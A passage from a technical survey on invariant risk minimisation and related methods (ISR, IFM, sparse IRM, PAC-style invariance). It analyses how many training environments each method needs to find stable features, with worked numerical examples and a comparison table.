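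ISR-Cov can do this because the model gives all spurious features the same variance, which changes between environments. If only ten of the 100 features changed their variance, ISR-Cov would identify only those ten. In the example above, every variance is 1 in every environment, so ISR-Cov could not identify any spurious features, however many environments it had.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on simulated data with five stable and five spurious dimensions and 10,000 samples per environment. ISR-Mean matched the best stable predictor once it had six environments, and ISR-Cov did so with two when the variances differed. IRM needed more than six.

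They also applied ISR to the internal features of trained neural networks. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with water and land backgrounds as the two environments. ISR-Mean raised an ERM network's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 62.9% to 76.1%, and ISR-Cov raised it to 82.5%. With features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, ISR-Mean did better, raising this accuracy from 53.0% to 71.8%, while ISR-Cov raised it only to 55.8%. Both tests favour the method, because splitting the photographs by background already identifies the spurious feature.

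Having more classes also reduces the number of environments needed. The extended version, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, shows that with $k$ classes about $d_e/k + 1$ environments are enough, because each class supplies its own difference of means. For 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101. This reduction requires the spurious features to shift in a different direction for each class. It doesn't occur in the two-class model, where the means of the two classes are exact opposites, so the second class repeats the information in the first. Without this symmetry, two classes would need 51 environments for the same 100 dimensions.

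### Iterative feature matching

Chen and colleagues work with the richer covariances described earlier. Each environment's covariance matrix for the spurious features has a random part, $G_eG_e^\top$, where the entries of $G_e$ are independent standard normal draws, and an adversary may choose the rest. The stable features keep the same mean and covariance everywhere. Iterative feature matching (IFM) then proceeds as follows, given the number of stable dimensions:

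1. Split the training environments into disjoint groups.
2. In the first group, look for a projection of the input under which the covariance given the label is the same in every environment of the group. Of all such projections, take one that keeps the most dimensions.
3. Replace the input by its projection and repeat the search with the next group.
4. Stop when only as many dimensions remain as there are stable ones, and train a classifier on them by ERM.

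The stable features match in every group, so any projection that drops one can be enlarged by putting it back. The largest projection therefore removes only spurious dimensions.

Counting equations shows why a few environments can remove so many dimensions at once. Choosing a 50-dimensional projection of 100 spurious dimensions means choosing $50 \times 50 = 2{,}500$ free numbers. The projected covariance has $50 \times 51/2 = 1{,}275$ distinct entries, which must be the same in every environment, so each environment after the first adds 1,275 equations. Three environments impose 2,550 equations on 2,500 unknowns. With random covariances one expects no solution, so at most 49 spurious dimensions survive.

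A single direction is much harder to rule out. It has 99 free numbers, and each environment after the first adds only one equation, so excluding all single directions takes 101 environments. IFM needs fewer because it does not start by ruling out every single direction. Many single directions still match after the first group of environments, but IFM discards those outside the large projection it keeps. By the time it has to rule out single directions, few dimensions are left for them to lie in.

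By the same count, groups of three environments reduce the spurious dimensions from 100 to 49, 24, 11, 5, 2 and finally 0. This takes six rounds and 18 environments. Doubling the number of spurious dimensions adds about one round.

Each round needs fresh environments because the previous projection was fitted to the old ones and matches them by construction, so testing it on them again would reveal nothing. In a new group, the random part of the covariances is independent of all earlier choices.

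To turn the count into a proof, Chen and colleagues start with one fixed projection onto $k$ spurious dimensions and two new environments. The random parts of the two covariances give each off-diagonal entry of their difference a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d_e}$, or about 14 when $d_e = 100$. The two environments match under the projection only if all of these entries are zero. Over a group of $E$ environments, the probability that the entries are even collectively small is at most about $e^{-cEk(k-1)}$, where $c$ is a constant.

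There are infinitely many projections, so a union bound cannot cover them directly. The second step replaces them by a finite grid, called a covering, that has a member close to every projection. The logarithm of its size is about $k(d_e-k)$ times a logarithmic factor. By the union bound, the chance that any member of the grid nearly matches is small if $Ek(k-1)$ exceeds this logarithm, which means

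$$E \ \gtrsim\ \frac{d_e-k}{k-1}\,\times\,\text{a logarithmic factor}.$$

The last step extends the result from the grid to all projections. Each projection in the grid fails to match by a clear margin, so the projections close to it also fail to match.

For $k = d_e/2$ the fraction is about 1, and for $k=2$ it is about $d_e$, which agrees with the count of equations. If each round halves the number of spurious dimensions, the fraction stays near 1 and about $\log_2 d_e$ rounds are enough. Chen and colleagues state the total as $O(\log d_e)$ environments. This omits the logarithmic factor within each round, which can itself grow like $\log d_e$, so the proof as written gives a total of order $(\log d_e)^2$, still far below $d_e$ when $d_e$ is large.

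Like the binomial model's bound on failure, $m(1-p)^n$, the bound in this proof is a number of candidates multiplied by a probability that shrinks exponentially with the number of environments. Here, though, each environment tests a projection through $k(k-1)/2$ separate entries, which offsets the enormous number of candidates.

The proof also assumes that every environment has its own random covariance. If only one hospital in five had a new covariance, the number of environments needed would rise from the 18 above to 175, using the Chernoff formula with $\delta = 0.01$. The formula gave 677 for IRM with the same 100 spurious dimensions.

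### ERM and IRM under the same model

The richer covariances do not help IRM, which can still fail with $d_e$ or fewer environments, as the ellipsoid argument showed.

For ERM, Chen and colleagues prove that high training accuracy is itself a warning sign. A linear classifier's score has an average of $a + b_e$ for positive examples, where $a$ comes from the stable features and $b_e$ from the spurious ones. If the classifier's accuracy in a training environment is at least

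$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2\|\mu_c\|}{\min(\sigma_c,\sigma_s)}\right),$$

then $b_e$ must be at least as large as $a$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the stable features, and $\sigma_s$ is a lower limit on that of the spurious ones. In a test environment that reverses the spurious means, the average becomes $a - b_e$, which is zero or negative, and the classifier does no better than guessing.

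Suppose $\|\mu_c\|$ is 0.3 and both standard deviations are 1. The best stable rule is then right 62% of the time, and any linear classifier that is right more than 73% of the time in every training environment fails the reversed test in all of them.

This step of the argument holds for any number of environments, but the number still matters because, with at most $d_e$ environments and linearly independent means, some combination of spurious features predicts the label in the same direction in all of them. If the spurious means are large, a classifier can use that combination to exceed the threshold. Chen and colleagues don't prove that ERM exceeds it, but they argue that it probably does when the spurious features far outnumber the stable ones.

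### Why the two-environment shortcut is brittle

Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs only two environments, fewer than IFM needs under the same model. It subtracts one environment's covariance for class 1 from the other's and projects out every direction in which the difference is non-zero. Because the model's matrices are random, the difference covers all the spurious directions with probability 1. The algorithm is essentially ISR-Cov, which Wang and colleagues developed at about the same time.

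Chen and colleagues call their algorithm "extremely brittle" because it relies on the exact data model and doesn't carry over to other settings. For instance, if the covariance of the stable features also changes slightly between two hospitals, the algorithm discards those features because they too appear in the difference between the hospitals' covariances.

Limited data cause the same problem. With 10,000 samples per environment, the measured difference between two variances that both equal 1 has a standard error of 0.02. No direction then has a measured difference of exactly zero, and a spurious feature whose variance changes by only 0.01 is likely to look stable. Wang and colleagues make ISR-Cov more robust by running it on many pairs of environments and combining the resulting subspaces, but this requires more environments and so loses some of the saving.

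IFM was meant to explain why common feature-matching methods can work. One such method, CORAL (correlation alignment), trains a neural network so that its internal features have similar means and covariances in every environment. Unlike IFM, CORAL trains the features and the classifier together and uses all environments at once, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, both CORAL and IFM needed fewer environments than ERM and IRM.

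ISR, IFM and CORAL require more of the stable features than IRM does. IRM requires the average label given the features to stay the same across environments, whereas these methods require the means or covariances of the features given the label to stay the same.

The two conditions can conflict. Suppose an X-ray finding has grades 0, 1 and 2, which mean a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of disease at every hospital. At one hospital, half the patients have grade 0 and half have grade 2. At another, 80% have grade 1 and 10% have each of the other grades. Among patients with the disease, the grade has a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.36 at the first hospital, and a mean of 1.16 and a variance of 0.17 at the second. IRM would keep the grade because each grade carries the same chance of disease at both hospitals, but a method that matches means or covariances would treat it as spurious.

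### When two environments are enough for IRM itself

Kamath and colleagues keep IRM's constraint but restrict how environments may vary. Each environment is described by a parameter $\theta$, which may be a vector and ranges over a connected open set. They also assume that inputs and labels take finitely many values, and that the probability of each input-label pair is an analytic function of $\theta$ (one that equals its power series near every point). Then, for almost every choice of two or more training environments, a predictor that is invariant across them is invariant across the whole family. The exceptions have measure zero, so two environments drawn from a continuous distribution over $\theta$ suffice with probability 1.

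The proof uses the fact that, for any representation and feature value, the average label is an analytic function of $\theta$, so it cannot be constant on one stretch and vary on another. If it changes anywhere in the family, two randomly chosen environments give different averages with probability 1. With finitely many inputs, there are only finitely many ways for a representation to merge them, so the probability that any non-invariant representation appears invariant across the two environments is zero.

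This also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict the $d_e+1$ threshold. Features in the Gaussian model can take infinitely many values, and there are infinitely many ways to combine them. Any particular combination has probability zero of matching across two random environments, but the union bound does not extend to so many combinations, and every pair of environments has some combination that matches.

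Continuity alone is not enough. Kamath and colleagues construct a continuous family, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, in which training on every environment with $\theta$ below 1/4 still fails to identify what is invariant, because the distributions start to change in a new way beyond that point. The binomial model describes a similar situation, in which a marking behaves the same way in most hospitals and differently in a few. If the marking's agreement rate is exactly 80% over a whole range of $\theta$ and different elsewhere, the rate is not an analytic function of $\theta$, and the theorem doesn't apply.

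An analytic family can come very close to this. Suppose the agreement rate is $0.8 + 0.1\,\theta^{20}$, with $\theta$ uniform between 0 and 1. No two hospitals have exactly the same rate, so two are enough with unlimited data. However, the rate exceeds 0.8 by more than a percentage point only in the 11% of hospitals where $\theta$ is above 0.891. A team that can detect only changes of that size needs 40 hospitals for a 99% chance of including one of these.

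The result also covers only the full IRM constraint. For the simplified constraint behind IRMv1, Kamath and colleagues' general proof requires a set of training environments with positive measure, which means infinitely many. Two environments are enough in their two-input version of Coloured MNIST, but the simplified constraint can also allow predictors there that use the colour.

### Selecting variables instead of combining them

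A team that can measure the candidate features separately only has to decide which ones to keep, so it has far fewer possibilities to rule out. Fan and colleagues' invariant least squares, described earlier, does this for linear regression and can work with only two environments.

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, extend the approach to nonlinear relations. They assume that the label equals some function of an unknown set of variables plus an error whose average, given those variables, is zero in every environment. Their method trains a predictor $g$ against one opponent $f^{(e)}$ per environment:

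$$\min_g\ \max_{f^{(e)}}\ \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[\ell(g(X),Y)\big] + \gamma\sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\Big[(Y-g(X))\,f^{(e)}(X) - \tfrac12 f^{(e)}(X)^2\Big].$$

The first sum is the ordinary ERM objective, and $\gamma$ here is the weight of a penalty. Each opponent tries to predict the errors of $g$ in its own environment, using only the variables that $g$ uses. Its best choice is the average error given those variables, which turns the penalty into

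$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big(g(X) - \mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid X_S]\big)^2\Big],$$

where $X_S$ stands for the variables that $g$ uses. The penalty is zero only if $g$ gives the correct average label in every environment. This enforces IRM's full constraint for the selected variables, not the weaker IRMv1 version.

Gu and colleagues conclude that two environments are generally enough to estimate the true relation efficiently. The environments must differ enough to expose the spurious variables, so two similar hospitals would not work. A single environment is sometimes enough if the team already knows that the true relation has a simple form, such as a linear one, and that the spurious relation doesn't.

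Even with informative environments, invariance alone may not identify a unique set of variables. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* shows that adding other variables to the direct causes of the label leaves the set invariant, as long as none of them is an effect of the label. The direct causes are therefore the smallest invariant set but not the only one. This matters for finding the causes, but less for prediction, because the extra variables do not make the predictor unstable.

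Bayesian methods can show when the environments do not determine which features are stable, as happened with two environments in the simulations by Wu and colleagues. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) describes a simulation that adds environments one at a time. The second had the same spurious relations as the first, and recovery of the exact stable set improved clearly once a third, different environment was added. The second environment may also have helped a little, partly because the method's prior penalises spurious explanations more heavily as the number of environments grows.

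### Assuming that few features are stable

If most candidate features are spurious or irrelevant, a method can limit how many the model uses. Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, show that IRM needs such a limit when there are more features than training samples across all environments. A linear model with that many weights can fit every sample exactly. Its training error is then zero in each environment, so no other classifier can improve on it, which makes the invariance penalty zero too.

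Their model generates each spurious feature as a multiple of the label plus noise, and the variance of the noise depends on the environment. If the multiple is 1 and the label and noise both have variance 1, the best prediction of the label from such a feature is 0.5 times the feature. If the noise has variance 4 instead, the best prediction is 0.2 times the feature. Two environments are therefore enough if the noise variance of every spurious feature differs between them.

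With a limit of $d_c$ features, the number of truly stable ones, Du and Banerjee prove that minimising their objective selects exactly the stable features with probability $1-\delta$ if each environment has at least on the order of

$$\mathrm{poly}(d_c)\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal{E}|\,d}{\delta}$$

samples, where $\mathrm{poly}(d_c)$ is a polynomial in $d_c$, $d$ is the total number of features and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments. This bound is easy to misread as a requirement on environments, but it counts samples within each environment. It even grows slightly with $|\mathcal{E}|$, because the estimates have to be accurate in all of them. Du and Banerjee also correct the analysis in an earlier paper on sparse IRM, which had confused averages over the sample with averages over the whole distribution.

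A faster variant, trained in two environments on digits in ten colours, reached 63.0% test accuracy, compared with 58.9% for IRMv1, 28.3% for ERM and 71.4% for a network trained on grey images.

### The cost in computing time

Choosing ten stable features out of 1,000 by checking every possible set would mean comparing about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets. The exact sparse method's guarantee assumes such a search, and Fan and colleagues' method also must search over sets of variables.

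Du and Banerjee's faster variant takes ordinary gradient steps and, after each one, sets all but the largest weights to zero. In one of their tests, it took 4% longer than ERM. They prove that, under further conditions on the data, the resulting weights are close to those of the best stable predictor. Gu and colleagues replace each yes-or-no choice of a variable with a smooth random approximation so that they can use gradient methods. They support this step with simulations and real data.

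There may be no fast method that works in every case. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with a single stable direction and as few as two environments that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate number of samples. Any polynomial-time algorithm that solved these problems would also solve a sparse prediction problem that they assume is hard. They take this assumption from research on related problems and do not prove it.

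The construction starts with data from the hard prediction problem and adds one spurious feature whose relation to the label changes between environments. That feature is easy to detect, but finding the one predictive direction among the remaining features is hard, and would be just as hard without the spurious feature. More environments of this kind would not help, because an algorithm could generate them itself from the original problem. The result therefore shows that invariant learning can be hard because sparse prediction is hard, but it does not show that comparing environments is hard in itself.

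In simulations with four environments and 20 features, four of them stable, Zhou and colleagues found that the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search. They also list conditions under which fast methods work. One is that some matrix computed from differences between environments separates stable from spurious directions, as the covariance difference does in ISR-Cov.

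The table compares the methods. The results assume unlimited data in each environment, except the one for sparse IRM, whose guarantee allows for finite samples. As before, $d_e$ is the number of spurious dimensions.

| Method | What it compares across environments | Environments needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, linear Gaussian model | Average label given the features | $d_e+1$, or $d_e+2$ with unequal variances | Spurious means in general position |
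| ISR-Mean, two classes | Class means | $d_e+1$ | Class means of stable features never change |
| ISR with $k$ classes | Class means | About $d_e/k+1$ | Also, spurious means shift differently for each class |
| ISR-Cov | Class covariances | 2 | Stable covariance is fixed; all spurious features share a variance that changes |
| Chen and colleagues, two-environment algorithm | Class covariances | 2 | Stable means and covariance are fixed; spurious covariances have a random part |
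| IFM | Class covariances, in separate groups | Order $\log d_e$, times a further logarithmic factor | Same as for the two-environment algorithm |
| Full IRM, as analysed by Kamath and colleagues | Average label given the features | 2, with probability 1 | Finitely many inputs; probabilities analytic in the environment's parameter |
| Invariant least squares | Regression errors for selected variables | 2 can be enough | Linear relation; separately measured variables; every biased set changes its coefficients |
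| Adversarial method of Gu and colleagues | Average label given selected variables | 2 can be enough | Separately measured variables; environments that expose the spurious ones |
| Sparse IRM | Best predictor from a few features | 2 can be enough | Few stable features; noise in every spurious feature changes |

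## If a relation held in every sampled environment, will it hold in the next one?

Most of the requirements so far concern identification, which means finding the features that are stable in every environment of interest. Arjovsky says the missing step in the argument for IRM is getting from invariance across the training environments to invariance across all environments, and that the number of environments this takes depends drastically on the assumptions.

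A team with X-rays from many hospitals often only needs to know that a relation which held at every sampled hospital will very probably hold at the next one, if that hospital is a random draw from the same population. The relation may still fail at some hospitals, as long as they are rare. The team doesn't need to know the revealing probability $p$ to get this weaker guarantee.

### A finite list of candidates

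Suppose the team writes down $M$ candidate representations before it sees any data, each with a fixed rule for turning its features into a prediction. A candidate passes in an environment if its rule is the best possible one for its features there, and otherwise it fails. Choose a tolerance $\gamma$, and call a candidate bad if it fails in more than a fraction $\gamma$ of all environments. A bad candidate passes $n$ random environments with probability at most $(1-\gamma)^n$. By the union bound,

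$$\Pr[\text{some bad candidate passes all } n] \ \le\ M(1-\gamma)^n \ \le\ M e^{-\gamma n},$$

which is at most $\delta$ if

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{\gamma}.$$

With that many environments, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that every candidate relation that held in all of them has at least a $1-\gamma$ chance of holding in the next one. MIT's *Learnability and VC Dimension* gives the same formula for prediction rules tested on data points instead of environments.

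For example, with 20 variables there are $2^{20}$ (about a million) rules that each add up a subset of the variables. With $\delta = 0.01$, testing all of them takes 370 environments for a tolerance of 5% and 1,847 for a tolerance of 1%.

The formula looks like the earlier one for many spurious features, with $\gamma$ in place of $p$. But the team chooses $\gamma$, whereas $p$ is a property of the population that it seldom knows. A sample of 370 hospitals will almost certainly rule out a candidate that fails at 30% of all hospitals. A candidate that fails at one hospital in 10,000 will probably not be ruled out, but it has only a one in 10,000 chance of failing at the next hospital.

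### Infinite lists

If the rules contain adjustable weights, the list of candidates is infinite and $\ln M$ is no help. But candidates that pass and fail in exactly the same environments are interchangeable for this argument, so only the number of distinct pass-fail patterns matters.

The VC dimension here is the largest number $D$ of environments on which the candidates can produce all $2^D$ possible patterns. On those environments, the candidates behave like a list of $2^D$ rules. Teaching notes from UMass use this to explain why $D$ should replace the logarithm of the list's length, since $\ln 2^D$ is about $0.69D$.

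On larger samples, the number of patterns grows only as a power of $n$. If $D = 3$, the candidates can produce at most 166,751 of the about $10^{30}$ conceivable patterns on 100 environments.

A union bound over these patterns needs some care, because the patterns depend on which environments the team happens to draw. The standard proof imagines a second sample of $n$ environments. A bad candidate that passed the whole first sample would probably fail at least $\gamma n/2$ times in the second. If one shuffles the $2n$ environments at random, the chance that all those failures land in the second half is at most $2^{-\gamma n/2}$. Shuffling doesn't change which $2n$ environments there are, so the union bound can run over their patterns. For $n \ge 8/\gamma$ this gives

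$$\Pr[\text{some bad candidate passes all } n] \ \le\ 2\,\Pi(2n)\,2^{-\gamma n/2},$$

where $\Pi(2n)$ is the largest number of patterns on $2n$ environments. With $D = 3$, $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, about 1,600 environments are enough. In general, the number grows in proportion to $\big(D\ln(1/\gamma) + \ln(1/\delta)\big)/\gamma$.

### Random interventions on a causal model

Parulekar and colleagues apply this argument to invariance. The "PAC" in their title stands for "probably approximately correct". Here $\delta$ quantifies "probably", and $\gamma$, which they write as $\delta'$, quantifies "approximately".

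The environments come from a linear structural equation model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise, and no variable causes itself, even indirectly. The learner predicts one variable, the target $Y$, from the other $d$ variables.

Environments differ by interventions. A hard intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, so its causes no longer affect it. A soft intervention changes the weights in the variable's equation but not its noise. The equation for $Y$ never changes, so at least one invariant rule exists, the one that uses the direct causes of $Y$ with their true weights. Training and test interventions are drawn independently from the same distribution, and the learner doesn't know which variables each intervention affected.

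The VC argument requires that each environment can be marked pass or fail on its own, and IRM's constraint can't be checked that way. Every set of features has some best weights at a single hospital, so no set could fail there. A set fails only when its best weights differ between two hospitals.

Parulekar and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the classifier, or head, in advance. When the task is to select features, the representation multiplies each variable $X_i$ by a number $\varphi_i$, and the head adds up the results with weight 1 each. The prediction is $\sum_i \varphi_i X_i$, so the weights belong to the representation, and "use $X_2$ with weight 1.5" and "use $X_2$ with weight 2" become separate candidates. An environment where the best weight is 2 is enough to reject the rule with 1.5. IRMv1 also fixes its classifier, but only to make the optimisation practical.

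The test allows some slack for finite data. A candidate passes in environment $e$ if

$$\big\|\nabla_f R^e(f \circ \Phi)\big\| \ \le\ \varepsilon \quad\text{at the fixed head } f.$$

Under squared error, each component of this gradient is twice the average product of one scaled feature, $\varphi_iX_i$, and the prediction error. The test therefore checks whether the errors are nearly uncorrelated with the features in use. A candidate whose weights are all close to zero passes in every environment, because small weights shrink the gradient, but it has almost no predictive power. The guarantee still covers it, since Parulekar and colleagues don't require candidates to have a low training error.

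### The bounds

Fixing the head makes the list of candidates infinite, so the next step is to bound its VC dimension. Each component of the gradient is a polynomial of degree two in the weights $\varphi_i$, so the gradient's squared length has degree four. Each term is a product of at most four weights, multiplied by a coefficient that depends only on the environment. Treating these products as coordinates makes the condition for passing linear, so the environments in which a candidate passes all lie on one side of a flat boundary. There are at most $(d+1)^4$ coordinates, and flat boundaries in $N$ dimensions have VC dimension $N+1$, so $D$ grows no faster than $d^4$.

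If the interventions always affect the same few variables, the values or weights that the interventions set can serve as coordinates instead. For $k$ hard interventions, the squared gradient contains products of at most four of the assigned values, which gives $k^4$ products. For soft interventions on $k$ variables with at most $r$ direct causes each, Parulekar and colleagues count $r^{4k}$ products.

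| Interventions | $D$ grows at most like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any, selecting from $d$ variables | $d^4$ | 160,000 for $d=20$ |
| Any, general linear representation | $d^8$ | 25.6 billion for $d=20$ |
| Hard, on the same $k$ variables | $k^4$ | 81 for $k=3$ |
| Soft, on the same $k$ variables | $r^{4k}$ | 4,096 for $k=3$, $r=2$ |

In their theorems, the number of environments is on the order of $\big(D + \ln(1/\delta)\big)/\gamma$. The standard proof, which covers every candidate relation that held in all the sampled environments, also multiplies $D$ by $\ln(1/\gamma)$, which is about 3 at a tolerance of $\gamma = 5\%$.

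The $d^8$ bound comes closest to IRM on raw inputs, because it applies even when the learner sees only linear mixtures of the variables, provided some linear map can recover the direct causes of $Y$. A general linear representation has $d^2$ adjustable numbers instead of $d$, and there are about $d^8$ products of four of them.

The formula for soft interventions is only a rough guide. It leaves out products that contain fewer than two weights from some variable, and for $r = 1$ it equals 1 however many variables change. It also grows so fast that the general bound is often smaller. With $k = 3$ and $r = 3$ the formula gives 531,441, while the general bound for interventions of any kind on 20 variables is 160,000.

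For selecting features, a simpler argument that is not in their paper needs far fewer environments, provided that invariance is exact, data are unlimited and every subset of variables has a single best set of weights in each environment. The team uses the first environment to fix the weights for every subset. This leaves a finite list of $2^d$ rules, and the remaining $n-1$ environments are independent of how the team made the list. The finite-list formula then gives

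$$n \ \ge\ 1 + \frac{d\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma},$$

or 371 environments for 20 variables with $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$. Parulekar and colleagues' bound, at 160,000 divided by 0.05, is of the order of 3.2 million. Part of the difference is the price of approximate invariance, since the first environment then allows a range of weights for each subset and the list is infinite again.

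Each environment must also supply enough data to measure the gradients. If no variable exceeds $L$ in size, Parulekar and colleagues show that

$$\frac{4dL^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left[\ln\frac{2dn}{\delta} + d^2\ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{8d^{3/2}}{\varepsilon}\Big)\right]$$

samples in each of the $n$ environments are enough. A candidate that passes on the samples with slack $\varepsilon$ then passes in most new environments with slack $2\varepsilon$. The proof places a fine grid over the representations and applies the union bound to it, which produces the term with $d^2$. For 20 variables, $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and 1,000 environments, the formula gives about 28.5 million samples per environment. The number of environments hardly affects this figure, because it appears only inside a logarithm.

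A representation that stays invariant may still become less accurate. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments in which an invariant predictor's loss ranges from 0.455 to almost 0.5, where 0.5 is the loss from always predicting zero. Guarantees on the error itself are therefore different from guarantees of invariance. For example, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) bounds how a predictor's risk varies over random environments.

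### A chain with one revealing environment

An example from Parulekar and colleagues shows how much easier probable invariance can be than identification. The variables form a chain,

$$X_1 \to X_2 \to \dots \to X_d \to Y,$$

and $X_1$ always equals 1. In each environment, an intervention sets $X_2$ to zero with probability one half, and otherwise $X_2$ copies $X_1$. The same happens independently at every later variable up to $X_d$, each of which copies the one before it unless an intervention sets it to zero. The target depends only on $X_d$.

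The value 1 therefore reaches the target only if no intervention breaks the chain. If any intervention does, $X_d$ is zero, the target averages zero, and the best weight on $X_1$ alone is zero. Otherwise, the best weight is 1. So $X_1$ is not invariant, but we can't detect this without sampling an environment where the chain is unbroken.

With 20 variables, 19 of them must go without intervention, which has probability $2^{-19}$, or one in 524,288. The formula for a single revealing environment gives about 2.4 million draws for a 99% chance of seeing the unbroken chain. Each additional variable doubles the number of draws.

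A team with 1,000 environments will almost certainly conclude, wrongly, that $X_1$ is invariant with weight zero, because it has only a 0.2% chance of having seen an environment that contradicts this. Yet if the next environment comes from the same distribution, the probability that it contradicts the conclusion is only one in 524,288.

Kamath and colleagues' two-environment theorem does not apply here, because these interventions either happen or don't, instead of varying smoothly. Parulekar and colleagues point out that two environments would be enough only if one of them were the unbroken chain.

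The polynomial bound is presented as a way to avoid the exponential number of draws that identification requires, but it has an advantage only in larger problems. At a tolerance of $\gamma = 1\%$, $d^4/\gamma$ is 16 million for $d = 20$ variables, more than the 2.4 million draws needed for identification. For 50 variables it is 625 million, while identification needs about 2.6 quadrillion.

The unbroken chain, which is the environment where nobody intervenes, still counts towards the worst-case risk. If a team learned from experiments and then left the system alone, every new environment would be the unbroken chain. The guarantee would not apply, because the new environments would come from a different distribution than the ones the team learned from.

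### Effects that cancel in every environment

Rarity is one reason a false invariance can survive. Another is that two causal effects may cancel in every environment the team sees. Parulekar and colleagues illustrate this with the equations

$$X_2 = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_3 = aX_1 + bX_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X_2 + X_3 + \text{noise},$$

where $X_1$ and all the noise terms are independent with variance 1, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the environment. $X_1$ influences $X_3$ directly, with strength $a$, and through $X_2$, with strength $b$. When $a = -b$, these effects cancel and $X_1$ is uncorrelated with $X_3$.

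The best weight for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is $1+a+b$, and from $X_2$ alone it is $1 + a/2 + b$. Parulekar and colleagues name $X_2$ as the variable that looks invariant when $a=-b$, but the calculation shows that it is $X_1$:

| Environment | $X_1$ alone | $X_2$ alone | $X_2$ and $X_3$ together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: $a=-1$, $b=1$ | 1 | 1.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Training: $a=-2$, $b=2$ | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 |
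| Training: $a=0.5$, $b=-0.5$ | 1 | 0.75 | 1 and 1 |
| New: $a=1$, $b=1$ | 3 | 2.5 | 1 and 1 |

Any number of training environments with $a = -b$ would leave $X_1$ looking as stable as the direct causes, $X_2$ and $X_3$.

Methods that infer causes from data usually rule out exact cancellation by assuming faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it. The standard defence is that exact cancellation has probability zero if the weights come from a continuous distribution. General position, the assumption behind IRM's thresholds, has a similar defence.

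In finite data, though, a near-cancellation looks the same as an exact one. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) measured how much of the space of possible weights lies close to a violation of faithfulness. They found that the share can be large even for ten variables averaging two neighbours each, with "close" defined as a correlation below 0.01.

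Several environments help if their weights vary independently. Suppose the weights $a$ and $b$ are drawn independently in each environment, uniformly between −1 and 1. Their sum is within 0.1 of zero in about 10% of environments, but the chance that this happens in five environments in a row is less than one in 100,000.

A cancellation that persists through a long series of environments therefore probably has a cause. For example, cold weather cools a house but also makes the thermostat turn up the heating, so the indoor temperature barely changes. The next house will probably have a thermostat too. Parulekar and colleagues use this reasoning to avoid assuming faithfulness and general position. If $a$ differs from $-b$ in more than a share $\gamma$ of environments, a large enough sample of environments will expose $X_1$. Otherwise, $a = -b$ will usually hold in the next environment.

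When all the training environments are identical, ERM's solution is invariant across them and will also be invariant in the next environment drawn, but the team has learned nothing about which features are stable.

### The seven-node experiment

Parulekar and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated model with seven variables, one of them the target, and all weights equal to 1. Interventions affected three of the variables. Hard interventions set these variables to values drawn from a standard normal distribution, and soft interventions replaced the weights on the arrows into them with draws from the same distribution.

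The experiment was run with each number of training interventions from 3 to 20, using 200,000 data points per intervention. For every subset of the six other variables, a separate linear regression was fitted in each training environment. A subset counted as approximately invariant if its fitted weights differed between environments by less than 2% of their average size. The experiment then drew 100 test interventions and measured the percentage in which the subset's best weights stayed close to the training average.

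Most of the subsets that looked invariant in training stayed invariant in a large percentage of the test environments. Regressing on all the variables in training, as ERM would, gave weights that matched the test environments almost 0% of the time. The interventions therefore changed the relations between variables, so the subsets did not pass merely because the test was easy.

The results are better than the theory can explain. Six variables have only 64 subsets, so the simpler argument for exact invariance has few candidates to cover. Even so, with 20 environments and $\delta = 0.01$, it guarantees only that a surviving subset fails in at most 37% of new environments. With three environments, the limit is a useless 99%. The bound of order $k^4/\gamma$ for three hard interventions would require about 1,600 environments at a tolerance of 5%, even before constant factors.

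They also tested the subsets on a different family of interventions, which randomly reversed the signs of the weights in the original model, except those on the arrows from the direct causes to the target. Fewer of the subsets' relations held in these environments than in new ones drawn from the training family. A subset can look invariant because the training interventions never change some part of the model, and a sign reversal may change that part.

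## How many environments does any learning method need?

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork and colleagues leave out the causal model and require only a low error in most new environments. A rural clinic that adopts a diagnostic tool, for example, may not care whether the tool relies on stable features, as long as it makes few mistakes there. The paper gives a number of environments that is sufficient for one simple learner, and a nearly matching number that every learner needs in the worst case.

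### One rule that is good enough everywhere

The training environments are independent draws from a meta-distribution, and the learner picks a yes-or-no rule $h$ from a given class. Write $\mathrm{err}_e(h)$ for the rule's error rate in environment $e$. The learner succeeds if

$$\Pr_{e}\big[\mathrm{err}_e(h) > \tau\big] \le \gamma,$$

where $\tau$ is the highest acceptable error and $\gamma$ is the share of new environments in which the rule may exceed it. As before, the learner may fail with probability $\delta$ because of an unlucky sample.

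The main assumption is that the class contains a rule whose error is at most $\tau - \alpha$ in every environment, where $\alpha$ is a margin. With $\tau = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, some rule has to be right at least 75% of the time in every environment, as the rule based on the digit's shape is in Coloured MNIST. This rule need not be the best in any environment, and the environments may differ in any other way.

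Low error in most environments is a stricter goal than low average error across environments. An average error of 25% could come from a rule that is perfect in three quarters of environments and always wrong in the rest.

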